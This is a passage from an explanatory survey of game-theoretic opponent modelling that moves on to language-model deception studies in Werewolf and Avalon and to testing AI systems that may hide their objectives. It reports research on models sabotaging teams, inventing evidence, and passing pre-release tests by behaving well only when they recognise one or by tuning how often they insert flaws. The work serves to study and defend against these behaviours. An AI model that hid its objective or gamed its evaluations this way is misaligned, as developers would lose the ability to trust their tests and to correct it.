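Johanson and colleagues introduced the restricted Nash response in 2007 as a compromise between trusting a model of the opponent and ignoring it. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model $\hat\sigma$ with probability $p$ and can do as it likes otherwise. In a zero-sum game, the player's strategy $\sigma$ then maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\sigma'}u(\sigma,\sigma'),$$

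where $u$ is its payoff. At $p=0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ the best response to the model.

Take rock, paper, scissors with a model that says the opponent always plays rock. Solving the problem for each $p$ gives three strategies.

| $p$ | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
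| ⅓ to ⅔ | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Above ⅔ | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row earns two thirds of the full gain at a third of the full risk. A player who switched at random between the equilibrium strategy and "always paper" would have to risk ⅔ to gain ⅔.

The trade-off between gain and exploitability can be more favourable in poker. Exploitability is the most that a perfectly prepared opponent could win beyond the value of the game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker. Against one opponent whose play differed slightly from equilibrium in many situations, a response with $p=0.5$ earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The best choice of $p$ differed considerably between opponents.

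A deceiver that knows the method can shape the model the player learns. Against a player who chooses all three options equally often, every option breaks even on average, so the deceiver can establish a pattern of always playing rock without expecting to lose. Once the player adopts the strategy in the middle row, the deceiver switches to scissors and wins an average of ⅓ a round until the model changes. Poker researchers call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem.

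*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes protection against such opponents from the ability to profit despite honest modelling errors, and finds that most earlier methods provide only one of the two. A restricted response limits the damage from both such opponents and modelling errors, but the player chooses $p$ and cannot directly set the size of the possible loss.

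### Setting the risk in advance

Li and Huang let the player choose the largest acceptable loss directly. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at set points during a match:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole confidence interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checks, so under the paper's sampling assumptions the chance of any false finding in a match is at most 5%.
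2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviations that fit the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model at several values of $p$. For each one, it then works out exactly how much the most damaging opponent could win, and plays a response only if that amount is within the budget.

The third step calculates possible losses without using the model, so a deceiver that makes the model wrong still can't push the player's expected loss above the budget, even if it knows the player's strategy.

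In Leduc hold'em, the budget was about 0.15 chips a hand, but a method that used the same statistics and mixed the equilibrium with a full best response had an exploitability of 2.04. Across 24 programmed opponents, Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence and then exploited fully. The ratio is this high partly because the waiting method never began exploiting any of the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations. None of the strategies from Li and Huang's method exceeded the budget in 36,000 test hands across three games. But in a larger version of Leduc, short matches often provided too little evidence to confirm any weakness.

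The method also requires a game small enough to calculate the worst case exactly. The budget applies to each hand separately, so the permitted expected loss adds up to about 120 chips over a match of 800 hands.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The budget can instead depend on how the match has gone. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) defines a strategy as $\varepsilon$-safe if it earns at least the value of the game minus $\varepsilon$ against any opponent. Its algorithm raises $\varepsilon$ when the player earns more than the game's value, lowers it when the player earns less, and adds a small allowance every round. The allowances shrink over time, so the average loss they permit approaches zero, but a player in a short match is not guaranteed the full value.

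Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, removed the free allowance and let the player risk only what the opponent has already given away by mistake. They call an opponent's strategy a gift if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which it isn't a best response. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the value of the game at risk, and then disproved it themselves.

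In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, the opponent can't give gifts, because every option breaks even against the equilibrium strategy. So exploiting even an opponent who always plays rock is risky. If the opponent can also fumble, which gives the player ⅓ whatever the player does, each fumble is a gift. The equilibrium strategy and the game's value of 0 stay the same.

The player keeps an account $k_t$, which starts at 0. In each round, it plays the strategy $\sigma_t$ that does best against its model of the opponent while risking no more than $k_t$. After the opponent plays $a_t$, the account becomes

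$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. Here is how the account might change if the player's model predicts rock.

| Round | Account before | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Average payoff | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Fumble | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | Rock | ⅔ | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

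In round 2 the player risks its ⅓ on paper. The opponent plays rock, which is a mistake against that strategy, so the account grows again. In round 3 the opponent wins back the whole account, and the player returns to its equilibrium strategy.

The account can never fall below zero, because the player never risks more than it holds. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v\big)=k_{T+1}\ge0,$$

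so the player's expected total is at least $T$ times the value of the game. The free trick from the previous method no longer works, since playing rock against the equilibrium strategy adds nothing to the account. A deceiver has to pay for every opportunity it creates. It can recover what it paid, as in round 3, but it can't make a profit. The player has no guarantee of keeping any of its gains either.

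The account records payoffs averaged over the player's own random choices, so a lucky win does not count as a gift. Suppose a player of ordinary rock, paper, scissors risked its actual winnings instead. It would win the first round a third of the time and then risk that point by playing paper. An opponent who expected this would play scissors and win the point back. The player would average 0 in the first round and −⅓ in the second.

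A player that knows its own payoffs can use this method without knowing what the opponent wants. The guard doesn't know its own payoffs, because its loss depends on the intruder's target. It would need a separate tally for each target, much like the tallies in Aumann and Maschler's strategy.

Hidden cards make gifts harder to count in poker. Even if the opponent reveals its hand afterwards, the player learns only how the opponent played that hand. The version in Jeary and Turrini therefore assumes that the opponent would have played every other hand in the way most damaging to the player. This can underestimate the gifts but never overestimates them.

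The original method also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{161}$ decision points. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game in the account with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts from. For example, a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, loses 0.1 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. If the opponent plays rock instead, the player breaks even and adds 0.1 to the account. The player can therefore exploit opponents more often, but the method now guarantees only that the player loses no more than 0.1 a round.

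### Teammates who may be adversaries

In a team, assuming the worst of everyone would rule out cooperation. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) look for policies that let a team cooperate even though one member may be an adversary. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component that may fail in any way, including maliciously.

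Their agents share one reward, and each sees only part of the state. At the start of an episode, nature gives each agent $i$ a type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if an adversary controls it. The agent's actual action $\bar a_i$ then follows

$$\bar a_i\sim(1-\theta_i)\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid H_i)+\theta_i\,\hat\pi_i(\cdot\mid H_i,\theta),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the loyal policy, $\hat\pi_i$ is the adversary's, and $H_i$ is everything the agent has seen and done. The adversary tries to minimise the team's reward. It controls one agent, and can't switch to another during the episode.

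Li and colleagues compare two kinds of equilibrium. In an ex ante equilibrium, the team's policy maximises its value averaged over the prior probabilities of the types. In an ex interim equilibrium, each agent uses its current belief instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

The ex ante and ex interim policies both average over who the adversary is but assume the worst about what it will do. The ex interim policy provably ends up doing at least as well as the ex ante one, because the agents eventually learn the true types by updating their beliefs with Bayes' rule.

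In practice, the agents can't apply Bayes' rule because they don't know one another's policies after training. Li and colleagues therefore give each agent a neural network that estimates the types from the agent's own history, and they train this network on episodes where the types are known. The adversary learns faster than the team during training, so the team always trains against a policy close to the most damaging one.

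The method was tested in a small matrix game, a four-player foraging game, and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. Each trained team was frozen, and an adversary was then trained to control each member in turn, with five training runs per method. The ex interim team came close to the highest reward possible under attack and matched a team that knew the true types. Without an adversary, it did about as well as ordinary cooperative methods.

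In the StarCraft battles, adversaries misled the other teams. In one battle, the adversary walked away and two soldiers followed, leaving the last soldier to face three enemies alone. In another, an adversary advanced towards the enemy, and two wounded soldiers from an ex ante team retreated as if help had arrived. The enemy then killed a third, weaker soldier. The ex interim soldiers protected their wounded and concentrated their fire.

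Li and colleagues also tested randomly acting teammates, distorted observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all attacks, the ex interim team's reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging, and 25.5% in StarCraft.

The proof that beliefs reach the truth doesn't show how the team would fare against a patient adversary, which can act exactly like a loyal teammate until the moment that matters most. The trained adversaries could have learned this tactic, but reinforcement learning doesn't always find the most damaging policy, so their failure to beat the team is only limited evidence that no adversary could.

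## Experiments with language models in hidden-role games

Li and colleagues' agents had to work out from one another's movements whether a teammate was disloyal. In the party games Werewolf and Avalon, players also talk, so researchers use them to test language models. Both are hidden-role games, in which each player is secretly assigned at random to one of two sides and at least one side has to infer who is on which side.

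Several recent experiments use a version of Werewolf with eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other's role. The other six make up the village: four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The werewolves pick a victim every night, and every day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

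A player's role is its type, as defined earlier, and the werewolves are the informed players. The game program assigns and records the roles, so researchers can ask a player at any point how likely each of the others is to be a werewolf, and score the answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a werewolf and 0 for anyone else. Lower scores are better. A villager who knows only that two of the seven others are werewolves can give each a probability of 2/7, for an average score of about 0.20. A villager who scores above 0.20 has therefore made less accurate estimates than one who ignores the conversation.

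The record doesn't show whether a speaker meant to mislead, so researchers who want to count lies need some other source.

### Equilibrium before language models

Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to good play in these games because a team's plan can be bad even when no single member can improve it alone. Loyal players can't avoid this by agreeing on a better plan in private before the game, because they don't know who their teammates are.

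Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, solved this problem by splitting every player in two. One half decides what the player does if it turns out to be loyal, and the other decides what it does if it turns out to be a traitor. Everyone else sees the player's actions but not which half chose them. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the loyal halves choose their strategies $x$ to solve

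$$\max_{x}\min_{y}u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is the loyal team's payoff and $y$ is the traitors' joint response.

The loyal team commits to a strategy first, so the traitors know how a loyal player would behave and can imitate one. If the traitors committed first, the loyal players could choose a long random password and all announce it in the opening round. No traitor could have planned to say it, so the announcements would immediately reveal everyone's side.

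The loyal players' chance of winning can depend heavily on what they share, as a small example shows. Two loyal players and one traitor vote to elect one of the three, and the elected player's side wins. If the traitor acts like a loyal player, the others can do no better than elect someone at random, so they win two thirds of the time. But if the loyal players' role cards carry different labels, A and B, everyone can announce a label before the vote. A traitor who says "A" or "B" duplicates one loyal player's label, so the player with the other label must be loyal. A traitor who says anything else reveals itself. The loyal players now always win, although the labels have no other use in the game.

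Carminati and colleagues proved that one can compute the equilibrium value in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, players can send private messages, and the traitors are a perfectly coordinated minority. Without private messages the problem is NP-hard. The loyal team's best strategy may involve cryptographic protocols that look nothing like conversation.

They also computed exact values for small versions of Avalon. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on it, and the team's members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds. Loyal players must choose success, but a single traitor can make the mission fail. The loyal side needs three successes. One loyal player, Merlin, may know who the traitors are, but the traitors win if they identify Merlin at the end. Mordred is a traitor unknown to Merlin. The table gives the loyal side's probability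 of winning.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Merlin | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Merlin more than doubles the loyal side's chances, even though Merlin has to use the information without appearing to have it.

Four years earlier, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, had built DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon. There are 60 ways to deal the roles, and DeepRole keeps a belief over all of them. After a history $h$ of public events, its belief in a deal $\rho$ is

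$$b(\rho\mid h)\propto b(\rho)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho\text{ is consistent with }h]\,\prod_i\pi_i(h\mid\rho),$$

where $\pi_i(h\mid\rho)$ is the probability that player $i$'s strategy would have produced its part of the history. The middle term is 0 for any deal that the events rule out and 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a traitor, which leaves 7 of the 10 possible pairs of traitors. Player 1 is in 4 of these, so logic alone raises the belief that player 1 is a traitor from 0.40 to 0.57. The last term then adjusts this figure for how each player has voted and which teams it has proposed.

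DeepRole trained only against copies of itself, so its likelihoods described players like itself. It still outperformed human players, both as their teammate and as their opponent. But it did not use conversation, which language models can process.

### Changing one player's objective

In ordinary Werewolf, a player's role determines its objective, so an observer who infers the role also learns the objective. In *Even More Deception* (July 2026), Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues secretly gave one player in each game a different objective without changing its role. That player tried either to stay alive, whichever side won, or to make its own side lose.

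The experiments used the eight-player game and four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. For each model, they tested a villager, the Seer, the Doctor and a werewolf, with 30 games for each objective. If the werewolves chose the player under study as their first victim, the program made them choose again.

When every player kept its normal objective, the village won about 71% of games. Including one village-side player whose only objective was to survive reduced this by an average of 13.75 percentage points. For every model, the win rate fell most when this player was the Doctor, who then protected itself far more often. The rate of self-protection rose from 5.7% to 38% for Qwen and from 15.3% to 70.3% for Gemma. Self-interested Seers revealed their role in 20% of their statements instead of 36%. These precautions didn't significantly improve the players' chances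 of survival.

Saboteurs did more damage, especially as the Seer, a role in which they lowered the village's win rate by 57 points in the worst case. A typical saboteur Seer reported genuine findings until the others trusted it, then invented evidence against innocent villagers. Such a Seer behaves much like a loyal one until it starts lying, so watching it gives the village little warning.

With 30 games per setting, the individual estimates are rough. The table gives the village's win rate in two settings, with 95% confidence intervals.

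| Player with the changed objective | Normal objective | Survival | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's Doctor | 67% (49–81%) | 40% (25–58%) | 30% (17–48%) |
| Qwen's villager | 70% (52–83%) | 73% (56–86%) | 33% (19–51%) |

Sabotage by a village-side player had a statistically significant effect in all 12 combinations of model and role. Self-interest had a significant effect in only one, Qwen playing the Doctor, where the win rate fell by 37 points. Fauchard and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, but 12 significant results out of 12 are still very unlikely to be due to chance, though the tests aren't independent because roles could share baseline games.

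The average effect of self-interest is better supported than its effect in any one setting because it is based on 360 games with a self-interested player. Even if the baseline contained only 120 different games, a fall of 13.75 points would be nearly three standard errors, by a rough calculation that ignores differences between models and roles.

Self-interest had the opposite effect on the werewolves' side. When a werewolf's only objective was to survive, the village won 40% of games with Gemma and 33% with Qwen, both significantly below the baseline. A werewolf can survive to the end only if its side wins, so this objective largely matched its original one. It also had less reason to protect its partner, which may have made it harder to catch, but the study didn't test this explanation.

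### Visible in reasoning, hidden in speech

Fauchard and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have noticed the change. The models write out private reasoning before they speak. A separate model converted each piece of reasoning into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into three groups without being given the objectives. The groups largely matched the three objectives, except that self-interested werewolves were hard to tell from normal ones. When they repeated the analysis on public statements, the embeddings for different objectives overlapped heavily.

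Votes were more revealing than speech. Saboteurs voted very differently from loyal players, but the game keeps votes secret. Other players' votes against the saboteurs hardly changed, which suggests that nobody had become more suspicious.

The other players did no better when asked directly. Twice a day, the researchers told each of them that a "Rogue" might be present, defined the term, and asked for a name. More than 90% of the time they answered that there wasn't one.

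The contrast between reasoning and speech is probably smaller than it looks. Many of the reasoning traces restate the instruction, with phrases such as "My sole objective is survival". A clustering algorithm, which groups similar texts, could separate the traces by these restatements alone, even if the strategies were the same. Reading the traces did reveal different strategies, but the clustering can't show how much of the separation came from them.

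Public speech also contained some evidence of the changed objectives. Observers could notice, at least over many games, that a Seer reveals its role half as often as usual. An embedding of a whole statement may miss this difference, but a classifier trained to look for it might detect it. These players therefore failed to detect the changed objectives, but a better observer might have succeeded.

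### When the speaker labels its own lies

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying and its detection separately. They ran 100 games of eight-player Werewolf. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it. Werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of turns, and listeners judged statements with 52% accuracy.

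The paper's tables don't support either figure. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 tabulated statements (76%) as deceptive. The counts of right and wrong judgements give an accuracy of about 57%, and every role's accuracy is above 52%, so the overall figure can't be 52%. The paper reports 7,320 statements in total, but its table by role covers only 324. The paper doesn't name the model.

Even 57% is lower than a listener would have scored by distrusting every statement, because about 72% of the judgements concerned statements that the speaker had called deceptive.

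The self-reports are a more serious problem. Ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves, although villagers have little reason to lie. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. A listener who correctly judged that a villager was trying to help could therefore lose marks. Deceptive speakers could also falsely label their lies as honest.

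Researchers can check some lies without asking the speaker. The program records whom the Seer investigated and the result, so researchers can identify a false report of an investigation. They have no such record for checking vaguer tactics, such as casting doubt on a quiet player.

The two studies also show that a win rate means little by itself. Both used four villagers, a Seer, a Doctor and two werewolves, but the village won about 71% of normal games in one study and 10% in the other, where another 20% ended without a winner. The models and details of the rules differed, and either difference could explain the gap.

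### Beliefs after an accusation

Scoring beliefs against the recorded roles makes self-reports unnecessary. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, drawn from 200 seven-player games. They showed the game up to each message to 40 open-weight model configurations with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each in the position of a surviving village-side player. Each model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely village) to +3 (surely werewolf). It then read the message and reported, on a similar scale, how far its beliefs about the two players had moved.

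Before the message, the models' ratings already partly separated the two sides. They rated true werewolves 0.8 points higher than true villagers in the smallest group of models and about 1.3 points higher in models above 10 billion parameters. After a direct accusation, suspicion of the target rose by an average of 0.98 if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if it was a werewolf. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser.

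When a model already trusted the accuser, the target's rating rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be lying. But an observer can't see the accuser's role, so if it trusts two accusers equally and finds their messages equally convincing, Bayes' rule requires the same change in belief for both. The nearly equal increases show that the models couldn't tell false accusations from true ones, but not that they mishandled the evidence they had.

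Accusations from distrusted players are a better test. Werewolves know each other and usually have little reason to accuse a partner, so an accusation by a likely werewolf should often make its target look more innocent. Averaged over all models, a werewolf's accusation still raised suspicion of the target by 0.14 when the model distrusted the accuser. Models with at least 30 billion parameters correctly lowered their suspicion of the target slightly, by 0.12, and became more suspicious of the accuser. The study included none of the leading closed models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness. It also reminded each model of its earlier rating, which may have kept the second rating close to the first.

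### Beliefs and actions

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a separate program that tracks the probability of each role from public events and the player's own private information. They compared 200 pairs of nine-player Werewolf games, with and without these probabilities in the players' prompts, using the same random seed for both games in a pair. The village side won 20.5% of games without the probabilities and 39% with them, a highly significant difference.

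Two other results count against the explanation that better beliefs led to better play. The players took the action that the beliefs suggested only about 21% of the time, and giving the probabilities to the werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. Perhaps the extra material made the werewolves play worse. The players without probabilities also received a prompt designed around beliefs with the contents removed, which may have handicapped them. Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved. Their audit is a useful warning, because the win rate alone would have suggested that the intervention succeeded by giving players better beliefs.

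Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, found a sharper gap in a chess variant that has hidden information, though it isn't a hidden-role game. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. The program records which piece is royal. On every turn, the language model chose a move and stated how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be royal.

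The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it had rated more likely than not to be royal. Only one was royal, whereas a well-calibrated player would have been right more than half the time. The model's Brier score for captures was 0.14, worse than the 0.02 for a player who gave every remaining enemy piece the same probability. Capturable pieces are less likely than others to be royal, which makes the test harder, but a calibrated player would allow for that when assigning probabilities.

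The other four configurations had smaller samples and showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The opponent was a fixed program that had no strategy for misleading the model, so deception didn't cause these errors. The model could still win games in which its beliefs were badly wrong. A defender that acts only when a model's reported confidence is high would first need to check that high confidence goes with accurate beliefs in the same kind of situation.

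### Training a detector on labelled tactics

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, tried to teach detection directly. They created 250 games of simplified Avalon with 5,000 statements, most labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or gaslighting. In each game, a loyal Investigator reasons about who the two traitors are and how they want to be seen. Saad and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to produce this reasoning, and trained one to name the tactics too. They tested both on 25 new games from the same source and on 20 games between people.

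The table shows how often each detector named exactly the two traitors. It gives the results for the better of two sets of training rewards.

| Detector | New generated games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17% | 10% |
| Reasoning only, before training | 24% | 40% |
| Reasoning only, after training | 64% | 40% |
| Reasoning and tactics, before training | 48% | 20% |
| Reasoning and tactics, after training | 72% | 35% |

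The best detector identified the traitors in 18 of 25 generated games, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol identified them in 16. On human games, training improved round-by-round guesses, but only one of the two versions improved its final verdicts, from four correct games to seven.

The way the games were made probably explains much of the difference. Language models wrote almost all the dialogue to fit assigned tactics, and some tactics were available only to traitors. A detector could therefore do well by learning how a particular model writes "gaslighting", without learning how traitors behave in general. Human traitors don't choose from a set list of tactics. The detector also never faced a traitor that knew how it worked and was trying to evade it, and the same was true of the observers with fixed methods of inference described earlier.

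### What transfers from the games

The experimenters wrote the hidden objective into the prompt in the misalignment study, and in the other studies it came with the role. They therefore know what the model was told to pursue, but being told also makes the objective unusually easy to find in the model's reasoning. A model that acquired an objective during training might never state it. The next section covers testing such models.

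The rules of Werewolf also make lying part of the werewolf's role, so how often a model lies in the game is weak evidence of how often it would lie without being invited to. Evidence of ability applies better to other settings, because a model that can maintain a cover story through several days of questioning has a skill it could use elsewhere, whatever its reason for using it. The earlier experiments on shaping observers' beliefs suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen that skill.

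Cooperative teams differ from these games because nobody expects a traitor. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied teams of language models on standard benchmark tasks, where some agents secretly intended to weaken the collaboration. According to Fauchard and colleagues, these attacks lowered performance and made the teams slower and more expensive to run. A score based only on correct answers would not measure the harm an agent can do by wasting its teammates' time when the final answer is still right.

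One defence is to tell every agent to be suspicious. Fauchard and colleagues cite work by Peigné and colleagues (2025) in which explicit safety instructions reduced the impact of attacks but also weakened cooperation between honest agents. In Werewolf, suspicion is part of the game and two werewolves are always present. A working team may contain no traitor, in which case suspicion weakens its cooperation with no benefit.

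## Testing an AI system that may be hiding its objective

A developer who tests an AI system before release is in a similar position to the guard. If the system has an objective that the developer wouldn't want, the system is the informed player, and the developer has to infer the objective from behaviour that the system chooses. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview for policymakers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds that rely on such tests.

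### What twenty clean tests are worth

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned, meaning that it has an unwanted objective. An aligned system never fails a test, while a misaligned one fails each test with probability 0.2. The system passes twenty tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is misaligned falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8^{20}}{0.1\times0.8^{20}+0.9}\approx0.0013,$$

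or about 0.13%.

The 0.2 comes from the system's policy, just as the guard's 90% and 30% came from the intruder's. If a misaligned system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise fails as before, the same twenty passes are weaker evidence that the system is aligned.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of failing each test | Chance of passing all twenty | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
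|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| Half | 0.1 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Nine in ten | 0.02 | 67% | 6.9% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 10% |

If the developer gains 1 from releasing an aligned system and loses 20 from releasing a misaligned one, release is worthwhile only when the probability of misalignment is below $1/21$, or about 4.8%. The developer should therefore release the system in the first two cases and hold it back in the other two, even though the test results are the same in all four.

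More tests can make up for partial recognition. If a system recognises nine in ten tests, about 220 clean tests would bring the probability of misalignment down to 0.13%. But the developer seldom knows the recognition rate. If a misaligned system is equally likely to recognise every test or none, twenty passes leave a 5.3% probability of misalignment, and no number of further passes can bring it below 5.2%.

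Aligned systems also make mistakes. If an aligned system failed 2% of tests, it would fail as often as a misaligned system that recognises nine in ten of them, and the developer could not tell the two apart by counting failures.

### A system that plans around the tests

The failure rate is fixed in these examples, but Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) let the system choose it in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They argue that tests of advanced systems will stop being informative about deployment unless testers allow for strategic behaviour, and that game theory can expose weak points in testers' reasoning.

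One example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. A company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if none reveals a deliberate security flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times. A naive argument for its safety rests on the assumption that a misaligned assistant inserts flaws in 1% of tasks, regardless of circumstances. Such an assistant would almost certainly fail at least one test, so if the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

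Now suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and picks its own probability $p$ of inserting a flaw. Once released, it gets 1 for each flaw and $u$ for each honest piece of work. It gets nothing if the company doesn't release it. It therefore maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000}\,\big[p+(1-p)u\big]\times10{,}000.$$

If $u=0$, the best choice is $p=1/1001$. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it inserts about ten flaws. A clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at about 27%, far above 1 in 20,000.

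Under the same formula, the assistant's best choice is $p=0$ if honest work is worth even a thousandth as much to it as a flaw. It then passes every test, and the company learns nothing about its type. This is complete pooling, but it protects the company because the assistant also does no harm after release.

That protection can disappear if the assistant sometimes knows for certain whether it is being tested. In another version of the model, some tasks contain a conclusive sign that they are tests or that they are real. If real tasks often contain such a sign, a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees one, and extra tests will never catch it. If signs are common in tests but rare in real use, the absence of a sign suggests real use, so the assistant may misbehave in an unmarked test.

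The developer therefore needs to know more than the share of tests that a system recognises. A patient system might recognise hardly any tests and still pass them all, by misbehaving only when it is certain that it isn't being tested. The developer in the first example would then stay at 10%.

Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. The models leave out the cost of testing, and most assume that the evaluator recognises harm when it occurs. They also take the system's payoffs as given, so they can't show whether any real system has such preferences.

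### Hidden types and hidden actions

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a model from economics in which a principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't. Adverse selection occurs when the agent hides its type before the deal, like someone selling a bad used car. Moral hazard occurs when the agent hides its actions afterwards, like an employee who shirks. On this account, a misaligned system that passes for an aligned one until release is adverse selection, and a released system that withholds what it has found is moral hazard.

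They apply this to both people and language models that supervise other models. Each supervised model works from its own instructions and limited stretch of text, so it has information the supervisor lacks. A supervisor that checked everything would lose the benefit of delegating.

Economists try to change the rules so that the agent gains by doing what the principal wants. In the paper's example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker digs hard. The worker finds either \$500 or \$2,000 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A worker on a fixed wage shirks, and the owner expects to make \$1,000. A \$100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the worker, and the owner's expected profit rises to about \$1,433.

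The owner can design this bonus because he knows that the worker wants money. A developer who doesn't know a system's objective doesn't know what would count as a reward, which is a serious gap if the system is hiding its objective. Rauba and colleagues leave the design of such incentives to future research. They also concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI system would be, and suggest public release as the nearest equivalent. Their account usefully distinguishes kinds of concealment, but they support the claim that scheming is an equilibrium strategy with only a verbal argument.

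### Deception from a mistaken model

A system may also deceive because it misjudges its situation. In *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly chooses between honesty, which pays $V_H$, and deception, which pays $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if it fails. Deception looks better to the agent whenever it thinks the probability of getting caught is below

$$p_{\text{critical}}=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F}.$$

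With payoffs of 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for failure, this threshold is 0.45.

The agent's estimate of the risk of getting caught must stay within a fixed range. When it deceives, it learns the value in that range closest to the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.8, so that deception averages −60. If the agent's range stops at 0.1, it settles on 0.1, expects to average 80, and keeps deceiving however often it gets caught. It resembles the guard who gave "archive" a probability of zero.

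An agent whose entire range is above 0.45 is always honest. If the range spans 0.45, the agent can remain honest, but it gets no evidence about the risk while it does, so an optimistic guess could still lead it to try deception.

Xu and colleagues tested this with six language models, using prompts to suggest a low, high or uncertain risk. Models with the low-risk prompt chose deception nearly every time, even when failure was almost certain. Those with the high-risk prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the uncertain-risk prompt deceived less as the true risk rose, but often still deceived when it was above 0.45.

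The experiment shows that a prompt can outweigh 50 rounds of experience. It doesn't show that training gives models such rigid beliefs, and the models may have just played the character in the prompt. The theory also assumes a constant chance of getting caught, so it doesn't cover an overseer who adapts. The cautious agent is a problem for testers, since a system that behaves honestly only because it overestimates the risk of getting caught will pass with its objective still hidden.

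### What models do when they recognise a test

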